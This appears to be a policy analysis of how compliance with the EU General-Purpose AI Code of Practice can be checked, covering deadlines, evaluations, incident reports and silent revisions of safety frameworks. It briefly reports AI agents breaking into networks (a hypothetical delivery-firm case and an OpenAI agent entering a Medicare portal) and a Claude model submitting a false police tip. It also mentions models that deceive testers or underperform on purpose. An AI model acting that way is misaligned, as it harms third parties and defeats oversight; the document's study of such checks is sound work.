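| 9.1 Look for serious incidents | The company told users and others where to report them | – | Whether it gave the suggested monitoring methods real consideration |
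| 9.2 Record them | The record has the nine listed items | – | Whether the analysis of causes is sound |
| 9.3 Report them on time | Reports met their deadlines | – | When the company had reason to suspect its model |
| 9.4 Keep incident records | The company keeps them for at least five years | – | – |
| 10.1 Keep other documents | The listed documents exist | – | Which decisions were "key" ones to record |
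| 10.2 Publish summaries | A published Model Report summary covers results and mitigations | – | Whether publication is necessary; what the company may remove |

Of the 32 Measures, 29 have a part that a rule can settle, 30 have a part that needs judgment, and only five involve tests. Measures 1.4 and 9.4 need only a rule, while 7.5 and 8.3 need only judgment.

These totals depend on counting by Measure. Counting individual promises instead would give rules a larger share, because Measure 7.3 alone has a long list of things that the Model Report must include. Some entries are also close calls. Measure 7.7 needs judgment only if a company wants up to 15 extra business days to deliver its report, and without that exception it would belong in the group that needs only a rule.

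Most entries in the rule column are about whether a document exists, what it contains or when it arrived, so a signatory could pass nearly all of them with poor work. For example, one superficial scenario for each risk would satisfy the rule for Measure 2.2, and an expert would have to explain why it wasn't enough.

### Four Measures in detail

Anyone can check part of Measure 1.3 by looking for a changelog, a version number and a date in the updated framework. The measure also requires the framework to be at least "state-of-the-art". To judge that, an expert has to compare it with other frameworks and with the research available at the time. The expert should date the finding, because an unchanged framework that met the standard in January could fall short by December.

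Measure 4.1 requires "measurable" risk tiers. Suppose a company sets a tier for cyberattacks at solving 60% of a fixed set of hacking tasks, and its model solves 45%. The test shows that the model is below the tier. But the company must also justify how its tiers keep the risk acceptable, and the score doesn't show whether the threshold should be 60% or 40%. Someone has to make the case for the threshold by relating the tasks to real attacks, including who lacks these skills today and what damage they could do with them.

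The company also has to leave a safety margin for abilities that the testers failed to draw out, improvements after the assessment, and people getting around the safeguards. With a margin of ten points, a model that solves 45% of the tasks is clear of the tier, but one that solves 52% is not. Subtracting the margin is mechanical, but its size has to be "appropriate for the systemic risk", which is a matter of judgment.

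The Code's glossary doesn't define "measurable". A tier isn't measurable in any useful sense if two teams applying the same definition to the same model often disagree about whether the model has reached it. But without a definition in the Code, a company might claim that "gives an expert meaningful help" is a measurable tier because experts can assess it.

Measure 7.3 requires at least five random samples for each relevant evaluation. A checker can easily count the samples but can't tell by looking at them whether the company picked them at random or by hand. The checker should ask how the company drew them and ideally repeat the draw from the full logs.

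Five random samples will usually expose a common problem but often miss a rare one. If a software fault spoiled half of the test runs, five samples would include at least one spoiled run 97% of the time (1 − 0.5⁵). If the model deceived its testers in 2% of runs, five samples would include a deceptive run only about 10% of the time (1 − 0.98⁵). A checker would need about 150 samples for a 95% chance of seeing one. The AI Office can ask for a "sufficiently large number" of further samples, but someone has to work out how many are enough for the problem they are looking for.

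Some of the seven indicators of a "healthy risk culture" in Measure 8.3 are easy to check, such as whether the company tells workers about its whistleblower policy every year. But the indicators are only examples, and a company can send the yearly email while its staff are still afraid to object. Another indicator is that staff actively use internal reporting channels. An investigator has to talk to staff to interpret the number of reports, because forty in a year could mean that staff trust the channel or that the company has many problems, and none could mean that there is little to report or that staff are afraid to report it. By contrast, the Code presumes that a company has fulfilled Measure 8.1 if it follows a detailed checklist of roles.

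### "Appropriate", "best practice" and "state of the art"

Many of the entries in the judgment column come from three terms in the Code's glossary.

- **Best practice** is what providers of these models accept as the best way to assess and mitigate systemic risks at a given time.
- **State of the art** is the forefront of research, governance and technology, and "goes beyond best practice".
- **Appropriate** means "suitable and necessary" for the purpose of assessing or mitigating systemic risk. A company can get there through best practice, the state of the art, or something more innovative than either.

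"Appropriate" or "appropriately" occurs 33 times in the Commitments and Measures, including three times in titles, and 53 times in the whole chapter. Fourteen of the 32 Measures use it. Commitment 8, on responsibilities and risk culture, has nine of the 33 uses, while Commitments 7 and 10, which are mostly about documents, have none.

The word "appropriate" can make a simple rule depend on expert judgment. Measure 1.3 requires "an appropriate Framework assessment" at least every 12 months. A company that writes half a page each July meets the deadline, but someone still has to decide whether half a page is appropriate. The word can also exempt a company from a duty. The checklist in Measure 8.1 includes external assurance "as appropriate", so a company could argue that its risks don't call for any.

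The Code gives checkers some help in deciding what is appropriate. Under its opening recitals, appropriate measures will often require at least the state of the art, unless a less advanced method can "conclusively" rule out the risk. A company that chose a less advanced method should therefore expect to explain why it was enough. Measure 10.1 requires signatories to keep track of why they chose a particular best practice, state-of-the-art method or more innovative method, if they rely on it to show that they followed the Code. The checker can ask for those reasons before calling in an expert. If the company has none, the checker can establish that mechanically, without judging whether the method was any good.

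Best practice is the easiest of the three to establish, because it depends on what the providers accept, and there are so few providers that a checker could ask them all. But the companies under review would then be setting their own standard, and if they all neglected the same danger, a provider could ignore it and still follow best practice. The low scores of the twelve published frameworks suggest that such a standard would not be demanding.

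State of the art avoids that problem but is harder to define. The *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, by Oliver, Peukert and colleagues, defined state-of-the-art evaluations as those that most AI safety researchers would accept as among the best indicators. In principle, a survey could have settled whether an evaluation qualified. The final definition doesn't specify whose opinion counts, so an expert has to argue from the research that an evaluation qualifies. The standard also changes over time, because a state-of-the-art method becomes best practice once every provider accepts it.

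A checker who misunderstands the Code's terms will apply the wrong standard. *Global AI Governance Overview* (Kyrychenko, Mudryi and Chaklosh, 2026) explains "state-of-the-art" partly as "current best practices", but the Code sets the state of the art above best practice. Under the paper's definition, a framework that only matched its rivals could pass. The paper also describes the Code's "trigger points" as computing-power thresholds that impose extra legal duties. In the Code, trigger points are moments the company chooses for lighter evaluations, and it can base them on time, development stage or user access as well as computing power. A checker who looked only at computing power could miss an evaluation due when the company opened the model to more users.

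The meaning of these words may become more settled with use. Signatories must read the chapter in line with any guidance from the AI Office. According to the European Commission, they have also set up a Signatory Taskforce, chaired by the AI Office, to help them apply the Code consistently. If such guidance set a minimum, such as three scenarios for each risk, part of Measure 2.2 could be checked mechanically instead of by judgment.

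### When a similar model escapes some duties

Appendix 2.2 of the Code lets a company treat a new model as "similarly safe or safer" compared with an older one for a given risk, which exempts the company from several duties. For that risk, it doesn't have to use independent external evaluators before release or give outside evaluators free access afterwards. If the label applies to every risk identified for the model, the company can also skip the six-monthly updates to its Model Report. It also doesn't have to publish summaries of Model Reports for similarly safe or safer models.

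The company first needs a "safe reference model" to compare with. This can be a model that went on the market before the Code was published in July 2025, or one that has since been through the full risk assessment and whose Model Report the AI Office has received. The company must know the reference model well enough to compare the two, and there must be no other reasonable grounds to believe that the reference model's risks are unacceptable.

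The new model must then meet three conditions, all of them for the same risk.

| Condition | What it requires | Kind of check |
|---|---|---|
| Forecast | The company doesn't reasonably foresee any materially different way for the new model to cause the harm | Expert judgment |
| Benchmark comparison | The new model scores no higher than the reference model on any relevant benchmark, within a "negligible" margin of error | Evaluation |
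| Catch-all | No known difference between the models could foreseeably raise the risk materially, and there are no other reasonable grounds to think it has risen | Expert judgment |

Suppose the reference model scores 62%, 48% and 73% on three biology benchmarks, and the new model scores 61%, 48% and 70%. The new model meets the benchmark condition. But if it can order supplies from laboratories and the reference model cannot, it may open a new route to a biological weapon, and an expert could refuse the label under the forecast or the catch-all. Good benchmark results are therefore never enough to justify granting it. It still makes sense to run the benchmarks first, because a clearly higher score on one relevant benchmark can be enough to refuse the label.

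The benchmark condition needs some judgment too. Someone has to choose benchmarks that are relevant and state-of-the-art, and the company may disregard "minor increases" in ability that don't materially raise the risk. Random error also makes small differences hard to interpret. If two models each answer about 60% of 200 questions correctly, and the results are treated as independent, the standard error of the difference between their scores is about five percentage points. Reducing it to one point would take about 4,800 questions. Appendix 2.2 requires a "sufficiently wide safety margin" for this kind of uncertainty, so a company shouldn't get the label just because its test was too small to detect an increase.

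Small increases can also add up. A similarly safe model can serve as the reference for the next model once it has been through its own full assessment and the AI Office has its Model Report. Five successive models could each score one point higher than the one before, leaving the fifth five points above the original reference model. Nothing in Appendix 2 explicitly forbids this, although the catch-all might stop it. A careful checker would compare each new model with the original reference model as well as the latest one.

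The company has to justify in the Model Report its use of the label, so the existence of a justification can be checked mechanically. If the reference model later loses its status, the company has six months to find another one or take on the duties it had skipped.

### The performance indicators that the drafters dropped

Earlier drafts of the Code relied more on numbers. The AI Act calls for codes of practice to include key performance indicators "as appropriate", so the drafters could decide how far to use them. In the first draft, of 14 November 2024, they proposed making indicators proportionate to the risks (European Audiovisual Observatory, 2025). The second draft followed on 19 December (Wolters Kluwer, *Second and Third drafts of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, 2025) and included what the European Commission called "preliminary examples".

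Commitments 4 to 18 of the second draft contain 46 indicators, 25 of which have a numerical target. The table compares five of the 46 with the nearest equivalent in the final Code.

| Indicator in the second draft | Figure | Nearest equivalent in the final Code |
|---|---|---|
| Share of evaluations for the highest risk tier that are state-of-the-art | 80% | Evaluations must be "at least state-of-the-art" (Measure 3.2) |
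| Engineering hours spent drawing out the model's abilities for the highest risk tiers, compared with the largest non-safety project | 75% | Testers must at least match the skills of likely misusers (Appendix 3.2) |
| Share of research hours spent on exploratory safety research | 10% | Evaluations must include open-ended testing (Measure 3.2) |
| Share of evaluations for the highest risk tier that the company repeats every six months | 100% | The most capable models need an updated Model Report every six months (Measure 7.6) |
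| Notice period before outside assessors may publish their findings | 60 days | The company can't normally delay publication by more than 30 business days (Measure 3.5) |

In these examples, the final Code kept numerical time limits but replaced numbers for quality or effort with words. Slaughter and May's *Copyright and the third draft of the EU GPAI Code* noted that the drafters also moved some of the indicators in the copyright part into the text of the measures.

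The drafters announced the change in March 2025 in the *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), which had no indicators and "instead sharpened the reporting Commitments". They told readers not to expect any indicators in the final version. They didn't explain the decision directly, but they said their main aims for the draft were to simplify the Code, streamline its structure and make it clearer. In both drafts they also warned against "unnecessary use of proxy terms or metrics", because they wanted measures that companies could not easily circumvent. LexisNexis (2025) described the third draft as a shift from prescriptive rules to a focus on results.

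Industry had objected to the numbers. *Key opportunities for improvement in the EU AI Act's second draft*, an unsigned position paper in the German parliament's lobby register, singled out the percentage of engineering hours and argued that a fixed percentage would lock in current methods and give companies less reason to develop automated tools. The objection is strong because hours measure effort, not results. A team that automated its testing and found more dangers in half the time would have scored worse on this indicator.

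Many of the other indicators were less mechanical than they looked. An expert had to classify every evaluation before anyone could calculate the share that were state-of-the-art. A company could also improve its score by reporting less. If seven of its ten evaluations were state-of-the-art, it would miss the 80% target. If it left two of the weaker ones out of the Model Report, it would pass with seven out of eight. Another indicator was that a company's assessments of its own framework "yield a positive result", which would have rewarded companies for not finding faults. Nine of the 25 numerical targets were 100%, so they added little to the measures they belonged to.

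Dropping the indicators therefore removed some mechanical checking, though less than you might expect from the numbers. A regulator could have used payroll and project records to check whether a company spent a tenth of its research hours on exploratory safety work. Under the final Code, an expert has to decide whether the company's open-ended testing was good enough.

The third draft didn't satisfy industry either. A second unsigned paper, *Key Considerations on the third draft of the GPAI Code of Practice*, still called provisions "overly complex" and "inflexible". It objected, for example, to qualifications like a PhD for the staff who test models. The final Code lists a PhD as only one indication of expertise, alongside three years of relevant work. Project DISCO, a technology industry publication, wanted "far greater precision, leaving no room for ambiguity". It is hard to satisfy both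 requests, because an unambiguous requirement usually gives companies little flexibility.

Critics outside the large companies were concerned about transparency instead. CAIDP, a policy group that took part in the drafting, said the third draft undermined transparency and moved away from the spirit of the AI Act. Hugging Face's *EU AI Act* (2025) also criticised the reduced transparency requirements. Neither complaint was specifically about the indicators, but transparency matters more without them. The public could have understood a missed 80% target without seeing the evaluations behind it, but an expert has to see how a company ran its evaluations to judge whether they are state-of-the-art. Under the final Code, companies give the full account to the AI Office, and the public gets at most a summary.

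## Checking dates, counts, documents and changes of wording

A checker can use a rule to settle part of almost every Measure in the Code, but has to write the rule before looking at the records. The checker has to decide which record to use, what counts as a pass, and how much deviation to tolerate. The checker also needs to know who could have falsified the record.

Measure 1.4 of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* is a simple example. It sets a deadline of five business days for sending a framework to the AI Office. The checker needs the date of the last internal approval and the date the AI Office got access. If a company approves an update on Thursday 17 December 2026 and counting starts the next day, the fifth business day is Christmas Eve. If Christmas Eve is a holiday, the deadline moves to Monday 28 December. The Code doesn't define a business day, so the checker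 has to choose a calendar in advance.

The company can't easily falsify the date the framework arrived, because the AI Office has its own record of it. The approval date comes from the company's minutes, and whoever keeps them could write down a later date to hide a delay. A checker can compare the minutes with emails, calendar entries and the file's editing history.

| What the Code requires | Record and rule | What to settle beforehand | Who could falsify the record |
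|---|---|---|---|
| The company approves its framework at least two weeks before release (1.1) | Minutes and launch notice: at least 14 days apart | Whether a limited preview counts as a release | Whoever keeps the minutes |
| The Model Report has at least five random samples from each relevant evaluation (7.3) | Model Report: count the samples | What one sample is | The team that ran the evaluation |
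| The company reviews who can reach unreleased model weights at least every six months (Appendix 4.3) | Log of reviews: no gap longer than six months | Whether a partial review counts | Administrators who control the log |
| The first incident report covers seven listed items (9.2 and 9.3) | The report: each item is there, or the company states that it doesn't yet know | How specific an entry has to be | The company's incident team |
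| The company keeps incident records for five years (9.4) | Archive: a sample of old records opens | Which date starts the five years | Anyone with permission to delete files |

For deadlines, it is usually best to allow no tolerance but to record how late the company was.

### Counts, documents and retention periods

A required count depends on how its units are defined. If a company groups ten hacking tests into one evaluation, Measure 7.3 requires five samples, but if it lists them as ten evaluations, it must provide fifty. A sample can also be a single reply or the full record of an AI agent working through several hundred steps. A company could choose whichever definitions let it disclose less, so the rule should first define what counts as an evaluation and a sample.

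The Code's glossary defines the items that follow "including" as the minimum, so a checker can use each such list to test whether a document is complete. Items that follow "e.g." are only examples, so leaving one out is not a failure.

A company could write last year's risk assessment today, so the document's existence now does not prove that it existed when the company needed it. One protection is a cryptographic hash, a short code calculated from a file. Changing even one character of the file changes the code. If a company gives the hash to an outsider on the day it approves a document, it can later prove that the document has not changed since, without having revealed its contents in the meantime.

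A recent creation date isn't always a problem, because Measure 10.1 lets companies keep the evidence for their key decisions in several places and compile it when the AI Office asks. A summary written last week is acceptable if the emails and minutes it summarizes date from the time of the decision.

Retention periods are hard to check because most are still running. Under Measure 9.4, the five years start from the date of the document or the date of the incident, whichever is later. The Code dates from July 2025, so none of these periods can end before July 2030. Companies must keep the descriptions of models, evaluations and safeguards listed in Measure 10.1 for ten years after a model's release. For now, a checker can request a random sample of older records and look at the automatic deletion settings. If staff discuss incidents in a chat program that deletes messages after 90 days, the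 company may be losing the earliest evidence. The checker should draw the sample from a separate list, such as customer complaints, because a list made from the archive would leave out any missing records.

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) used large-scale document checks to assess an earlier set of promises, the eight voluntary commitments that sixteen companies made to the White House in 2023 and 2024. The researchers split the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators and gave a company a point for each indicator that its own documents showed it had met. OpenAI scored highest with 83%, Apple lowest with 13%, and the average was about 53%. These scores are historical, since they cover only what the companies had published by the end of 2024.

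A zero meant only that the researchers hadn't found enough public evidence. Only one commitment, on public reporting, required companies to publish proof, so a company could keep any of the others and still score zero on it. A point could also mean little. All sixteen companies earned one for joining an information-sharing forum because they belonged to the same government consortium. Fourteen got full marks for labelling AI-generated audio and images, many because they made no models that produce either. Meta got a point for protecting children because of its partnership with Thorn, a child-safety organisation, even though encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation.

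Two of the researchers scored every indicator separately and agreed on 363 of the 480 scores, or 76%. If each awarded about half of the points, they would have agreed on about half of the scores by chance, and Cohen's kappa would be roughly 0.5. Wang and colleagues name vague wording as a core source of the disagreement. For example, their scheme scores "Advance privacy" yes or no, but readers can reasonably differ on what would earn a yes. Turning a commitment into a yes-or-no question therefore isn't enough to make it mechanically checkable. The researchers recommend that each commitment specify the evidence that would show a company has met it.

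Simple arithmetic also exposes an error in the paper, which gives the average score for protecting model weights as 17% in one place and 22.9% in another. With three indicators and sixteen companies, there were 48 possible points. Eleven companies scored zero and none of the other five got more than two points, so the total was at most ten, or 21%, and the 22.9% figure must be wrong.

### The training-compute presumption

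The AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10^25 operations. Comparing a model's total with that threshold is purely mechanical, but someone has to estimate the total first.

One way to estimate training compute is to multiply the number of chips by each chip's top speed, the training time and the average share of top speed the chips reached. Suppose a company used 10,000 chips, each capable of 10^15 operations per second, for 30 days (about 2.6 million seconds). If the chips averaged 40% of their top speed, the total is about 1.04 × 10^25 operations, just above the threshold. At 35%, it is about 0.91 × 10^25, just below.

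The other method uses the model's size and the amount of training data. Training a standard language model takes roughly six operations per parameter (or weight) for each token (a word or piece of a word) in the training data. A model with 170 billion parameters trained on 10 trillion tokens would need about 6 × 1.7 × 10^11 × 10^13, or 1.02 × 10^25 operations. Both methods are approximate, so a checker should use both if possible. If the estimates fall on different sides of the threshold, the company should supply better records before anyone accepts the lower estimate.

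A company that wants to stay below the threshold has a reason to underestimate its training compute, and it controls the training logs. Cloud invoices, electricity bills and delivery notes for chips are harder to falsify because other businesses hold copies. The checker also has to make sure that the company has counted all the compute, because the threshold applies to the cumulative total. Under the Act's recitals, that total includes fine-tuning and generating synthetic training data as well as the main training run.

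The calculation shows whether the presumption applies, but it doesn't show that the model is dangerous. A company can argue that its model is an exception, and an expert would have to assess that argument. Crossing the threshold also leads to another date to check, because Measure 1.1 gives a company four weeks from notifying the Commission of the model to approve its framework.

### One incident through Measure 9.3

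The Code's deadlines for reporting serious incidents depend on the type of harm.

| What the model directly or indirectly led to | Deadline for the first report |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| A serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of model weights | 5 days |
| A person's death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or an infringement of laws protecting fundamental rights | 15 days |

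The deadline for the first report runs from when the company becomes aware that its model was involved. The company then sends an update at least every four weeks until it has resolved the incident, and a final report within 60 days of resolving it. A hypothetical case set in 2027 illustrates these deadlines.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| Monday 1 March | An AI agent running on the company's model breaks into a delivery firm's network and copies customer files |
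| Thursday 4 March | The company's monitoring software raises an alert, but nobody reads it |
| Tuesday 9 March | An engineer reads the alert and suspects the model |
| Friday 12 March | The security team confirms that the model was responsible |
| Monday 15 March | The company sends its first report |
| Monday 12 April | First update |
| Monday 10 May | Second update |
| Thursday 20 May | The company finishes its fixes and declares the incident resolved |
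| Monday 19 July | Last day for the final report |

The updates were on time, and anyone can confirm that 19 July is 60 days after 20 May. It is harder to say whether the first report was late, because that depends on when the company became aware. If the unread alert counts as awareness, the five days ended on 9 March and the report was six days late. If the five days ran from the security team's confirmation, the deadline was 17 March and the report was two days early.

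Waiting for confirmation is hard to defend, because Measure 9.3 also applies when a company suspects "with reasonable likelihood" that its model caused the breach. An expert would have to judge whether the engineer had that level of suspicion on 9 March. If so, the deadline was Sunday 14 March, one day before the report. EU law's general rule on time limits moves a Sunday deadline to Monday, but the Code doesn't state whether that rule applies. The unread alert is also difficult, because ignoring it would reward companies for not reading their alerts, while counting every alert would set deadlines for thousands of false alarms.

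Deciding whether a breach is "serious" also takes judgment. The Code's glossary defines a "near miss" but not a "serious cybersecurity breach". Copying a list of delivery vans is probably not serious and copying a million home addresses probably is, but many cases fall in between. The two-day deadline also requires the disruption to be "irreversible". If engineers completely repair a power cut within six hours, someone has to decide whether it qualifies.

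The report due by the first deadline covers the incident's dates, the harm, the chain of events, the model involved, the evidence of its involvement, the company's response and any recommended action for the authorities. The company states what it doesn't know yet, and can leave the analysis of root causes for a later report.

An incident is "resolved" once the company has adopted measures to repair the harm, if possible, and to assess and mitigate the related systemic risks. Suppose the company had cut off the agent's access on 13 March and declared the incident resolved that day. It would have owed no updates, and its final report would have been due on 12 May. But an expert might find that cutting off one agent did nothing about the risk of another agent doing the same. A company could delay its final report for years by not declaring the incident resolved, as long as it kept sending updates.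 The checker should therefore record which measures the company relies on for its resolution date.

### Two reporting delays in 2026

In June 2026, an internal OpenAI agent broke into an Australian government portal for statistics on Medicare, the public health insurance system. The Code's deadlines did not govern this incident, but the dates show what a checker would need. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs them from documents that the government presented to parliament:

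- on 19 June, Australian time, the agent entered the portal while researching medical spending;
- by 12 August, OpenAI's security team had documented the incident internally;
- on 10 September, OpenAI emailed Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare;
- on 11 September, the agency's staff found the email, almost 36 hours after it arrived.

If the five-day deadline had applied, the first report would have been due no later than 17 August, 24 days before the email. That assumes the breach was serious, which is debatable. OpenAI told the agency that it had found no evidence of access to patient records, personal information or credentials, but the agent had read internal program files and created a small test file on the server.

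OpenAI later said it had wanted to finish its investigation and give a detailed account, but admitted that it should have shared preliminary findings sooner, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026). That explanation hardly justifies the delay under the Code, which lets a company file a first report and add missing details in a final one. Australia's prime minister also criticized the delay, as Kobie reported in *Australian prime minister says it took ‘way too long’* (2026).

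The delay was 83 days in both American and Australian time. Bot Mutiny gives it as 84 because it counts from the American date of the breach, 18 June, to the Australian date the email arrived, 10 September. One day makes no difference here, but it would under a two-day deadline, so the rule should specify a time zone. It should also specify where reports go, since OpenAI's email went to an inbox for tips from the public, which staff checked once a day.

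In the second case, on 18 July, Anthropic's model Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip about an unsolved murder in Philadelphia while generating and carrying out example tasks on randomly selected web pages, according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip on a Philadelphia unsolved homicide case* (2026). Anthropic notified the police on 7 October, CBS News reported in *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip" from Anthropic AI* (2026).

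Those dates are 81 days apart, and EU deadlines didn't govern this case either. To apply a rule like Measure 9.3, a checker would also need the day Anthropic realised its model had sent the tip. Then someone would have to choose a type of harm. A false tip could waste detectives' time or throw suspicion on an innocent person, but it doesn't clearly fit any of the Code's four groups. It might count as a near miss, which has no reporting deadline of its own.

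### Which changes of wording matter

Software can compare two versions of a framework in seconds and produce a redline, a copy with every edit marked. A reader still has to decide which edits change a promise and whether they strengthen or weaken it. Companies could help by explaining their changes, and *Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026) measured how often they do.

Zhu collected every public version of twelve companies' frameworks and each company's published accounts of its revisions, such as changelogs and announcements. Zhu then traced 710 commitments across twelve pairs of consecutive versions from seven companies. Zhu counted a change as material if it affected a commitment's scope, its threshold or trigger, who had to act, how strongly it bound the company, what the company would disclose, or what followed from a test result.

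Zhu then asked whether someone who read only the company's account would learn about each material change. There were three possible answers:

- **Announced.** Meta used to promise not to release a model that reached its "high" threshold. It now allows release with mitigations, and its changelog states the change.
- **Partially announced.** Microsoft used to promise a discussion of possible improvements to its framework every six months, and now promises one at least every twelve. Its changelog mentions "adjusting the update cadence" but not that the discussions would be less frequent.
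- **Silent.** OpenAI dropped a promise to "continue to enable external research and government access" and kept only an optional clause on outside evaluation. None of the twelve items in its changelog mentions this.

The silent revision rate is the share of material changes that the account doesn't identify. If M is the number of material changes, P the number partially announced and S the number that are silent, then:

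strict rate = (S + P) / M

lenient rate = S / M

For eight of the twelve pairs, the company published an account of its revisions. These pairs had 392 material changes, of which 134 were partially announced and 118 were silent. The strict rate, which counts both groups, is 252/392, or 64%, and the lenient rate, which counts only the silent changes, is 118/392, or 30%. The other four pairs were all from xAI, which published no such account, so they have no rate.

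These percentages depend on how finely someone divides the text. When Zhu counted changed sections instead of changed commitments, the strict rate fell to 49% and the lenient rate to 20%. The lenient rate also depends heavily on borderline decisions. It was 53% before Zhu re-examined the disputed cases and reclassified many of them from silent to partially announced. The strict rate was 67% before that review and hardly changed.

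Across all twelve pairs, Zhu found 306 material changes to existing commitments, and 75% of them weakened a commitment, removed it, or moved it to another document or a non-binding section. That share includes changes that both strengthened and weakened a commitment, but without them it is still 70%. It leaves out the 173 new commitments the companies added, so it doesn't prove that the frameworks became weaker overall.

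Under the strict measure, 70% of weakenings were silent, compared with 52% of strengthenings. Zhu found the same pattern in seven of the eight pairs, although some of those pairs had only a handful of strengthenings. Under the lenient measure, the difference almost disappeared (33% against 30%). Companies were therefore about as likely to mention the subject of a weakened commitment as that of a strengthened one, but less likely to make clear how the weakened one had changed. Zhu doesn't infer that they were hiding anything, since changelog writers may be keener to describe what they have added.

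A person has to judge what the edits change, as one of Google DeepMind's thresholds shows. In version 2.0 of its framework, a model reached the threshold if it had sped up AI development, or could, with progress "substantially accelerating (e.g. 2x) from 2020–2024 rates". Version 3.0 dropped the "2x" and replaced "2020–2024" with "historical". In its announcement, DeepMind said it had "sharpened" its thresholds.

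Zhu classed this as a partially announced weakening. A critic could reply that "e.g. 2x" was only an example, and Zhu's own rules normally treat the loss of an example as immaterial. But DeepMind also changed "can or has been used" to "has been used", so a model that could speed up research no longer reaches the threshold until someone has used it that way. That change may matter most of the three, but a redline would mark them all alike, and a reader looking for missing numbers could easily overlook it. Removing the number also affects checking, because an expert now has to decide what "substantially" means without a figure as a guide.

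Zhu tested the coding by repeating it with language models. The table shows their agreement as Krippendorff's alpha, which is read like Cohen's kappa. The last row covers only the changes where the coders had to choose between announced, partially announced and silent.

| Question | Three repeat runs, compared with each other | Two other models, compared with Zhu's final answers |
|---|---|---|
| Is the change material? | 0.92 to 0.94 | 0.94 and 1.00 |
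| What happened to the commitment (for example, weakened or removed)? | 0.90 to 0.91 | 0.92 and 0.92 |
| Did the company's account identify the change? | 0.76 to 0.80 | 0.59 and 0.60 |

The two lowest figures are below 0.667, the usual minimum for even tentative conclusions with this statistic. Most of the disagreement was about whether a change was announced or only partially announced. The difference between weakenings and strengthenings depends on that distinction, so it is the least secure of the main findings. The overall strict rate is more secure: on the same sample of changes, it was 52% and 55% from the two other models' answers, compared with 58% from Zhu's.

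High agreement on the first two questions is only limited evidence that they are nearly mechanical. All the models were versions of Anthropic's Claude, so they may share the same misreadings, and Anthropic is one of the companies in the study. No human coded the changes independently of Zhu, who also wrote the rules and settled the disputes. Two people who had no part in writing the rules could test how mechanical the questions are by coding the same sample separately.

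Version labels aren't a reliable guide to what has changed. Zhu found nine cases in which a company replaced a file without changing its label. Most of the edits were trivial, such as spelling corrections, but Meta made two material changes this way. After one of them, its framework no longer covered models that only match the most advanced ones. A checker who saves each file and its hash will notice such a replacement.

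Zhu proposes requiring companies to list every material change to a commitment, with its direction, in a form that readers can check against the text. Existing rules require less. The Code requires a changelog describing "how and why" a framework changed, and a company can meet that requirement with a general summary. Anthropic published more than 14,000 words about its move from version 2.2 to 3.0, but 58 of the 86 material changes were still silent under the strict measure.

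Zhu argues that a redline would satisfy the proposed duty, but the study's own evidence suggests it would do so only in part. Anthropic's redline from version 3.0 to 3.1 marked 15 edits. Six were editorial, and the other nine made up five material changes. The redline showed all five, but for two of them Anthropic published nothing stating whether the commitment had become stronger or weaker. A company would therefore need to publish both a redline and a list of the edits. A checker could confirm mechanically that the list includes every marked edit as either material or editorial, and then read the edits to see whether the company had described them correctly.

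## Testing models against capability thresholds

A test log can show that a company tested its model before release, but not whether the model has reached a capability threshold. Finding that out takes an evaluation, in which someone has to turn the wording of the threshold into tasks, get the model to do its best at them, and decide what the score implies about the world outside the test.

### From the wording to a verdict

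| Step | What the testers do | What needs judgment |
|---|---|---|
| Threat model | Describe who might cause the harm, how, and what the model would contribute | Which routes to harm are realistic |
| Task set | Choose tasks that stand for the hard parts of that route | Whether success at the tasks would mean success at the real thing |
| Elicitation | Give the model the tools, prompts, time and computing power to do its best | When to stop trying to improve its performance |
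| Pass mark | Set the score at which the model counts as having reached the threshold | Which score matches the danger that the wording describes |
| Result | Run the tasks and score them | Little if the scoring rule is exact, more if graders have to rate answers |
| Inference | Decide whether the model has reached the threshold | How far the result carries over to real conditions |

Only reading the test result comes close to being mechanical, and the result depends on every choice made before it. Suppose a threshold refers to giving novices "significant help" with a known biological weapon. One team thinks novices mainly lack knowledge, so it tests the model with written questions. Another thinks they mainly lack practical skill, so it compares how novices do in a laboratory with and without the model. The same model could beat experts on the questions and make no visible difference in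 the laboratory, and the two teams would then reach opposite verdicts even if both ran their tests perfectly. A checker should therefore read the threat model, the team's account of how the model could lead to harm, before looking at any scores.

The checker should also confirm from dated documents that the company set the pass mark before it had the result. A company that already knows its model scored 58% can easily find reasons for a pass mark of 60%.

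Elicitation is hard to check because nobody knows how well the model could have done if testers had tried harder. The Code requires testers to minimise the risk of underestimating the model's abilities, including the risk that the model underperforms on purpose. They also have to test the model the way people will use it. If a company plans to sell its model with a web browser and a coding tool, it has to test the model with both.

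In April 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, gave Claude Mythos Preview up to 100 million tokens for each attempt on a simulated company network. The model's performance was still improving at that limit, so the result was only a lower bound on its capability.

### The Code's three quality standards

Appendix 3 of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* requires evaluations to have "high scientific and technical rigour", which the glossary divides into three standards.

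- Internal validity means that the results are as accurate as science allows within the test setting, with no flaws in method that could undermine them. A company might show this with large enough samples, repeated runs under different conditions, and proof that it kept the test questions out of the training data.
- External validity means that the results are a good enough guide to how the model behaves outside the test. A company might document how its test environment differs from the real world.
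- Reproducibility means that other people can get consistent results from the same data, code and conditions. A company might give the AI Office its test code or have an outside team repeat the work.

A test can meet two of these standards and fail the third. If ten laboratories give a model the same biology quiz and all get 80%, the result is reproducible and may well be accurate, but it doesn't show whether the model would help someone working at a laboratory bench. External validity usually needs the most judgment, because someone has to decide which differences between the test and the real world matter.

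These kinds of evidence are only examples. Appendix 3 doesn't apply to the lighter evaluations at trigger points, so a checker should find out which kind of evaluation a company is relying on before holding it to these standards.

### Showing that a model has an ability

One success under fair conditions is enough to show that a model can do something. Showing that it can't is much harder, because the model might succeed with a better prompt, a larger budget or an approach that the testers didn't try.

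A model can meet OpenAI's "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity in two ways. It can find and exploit previously unknown flaws in many hardened, real-world critical systems without human help, or it can devise and execute "end-to-end novel strategies" for attacking hardened targets when someone gives it only a high-level goal. OpenAI first said it could not rule out that its Astra model had reached this level, and later said that it had.

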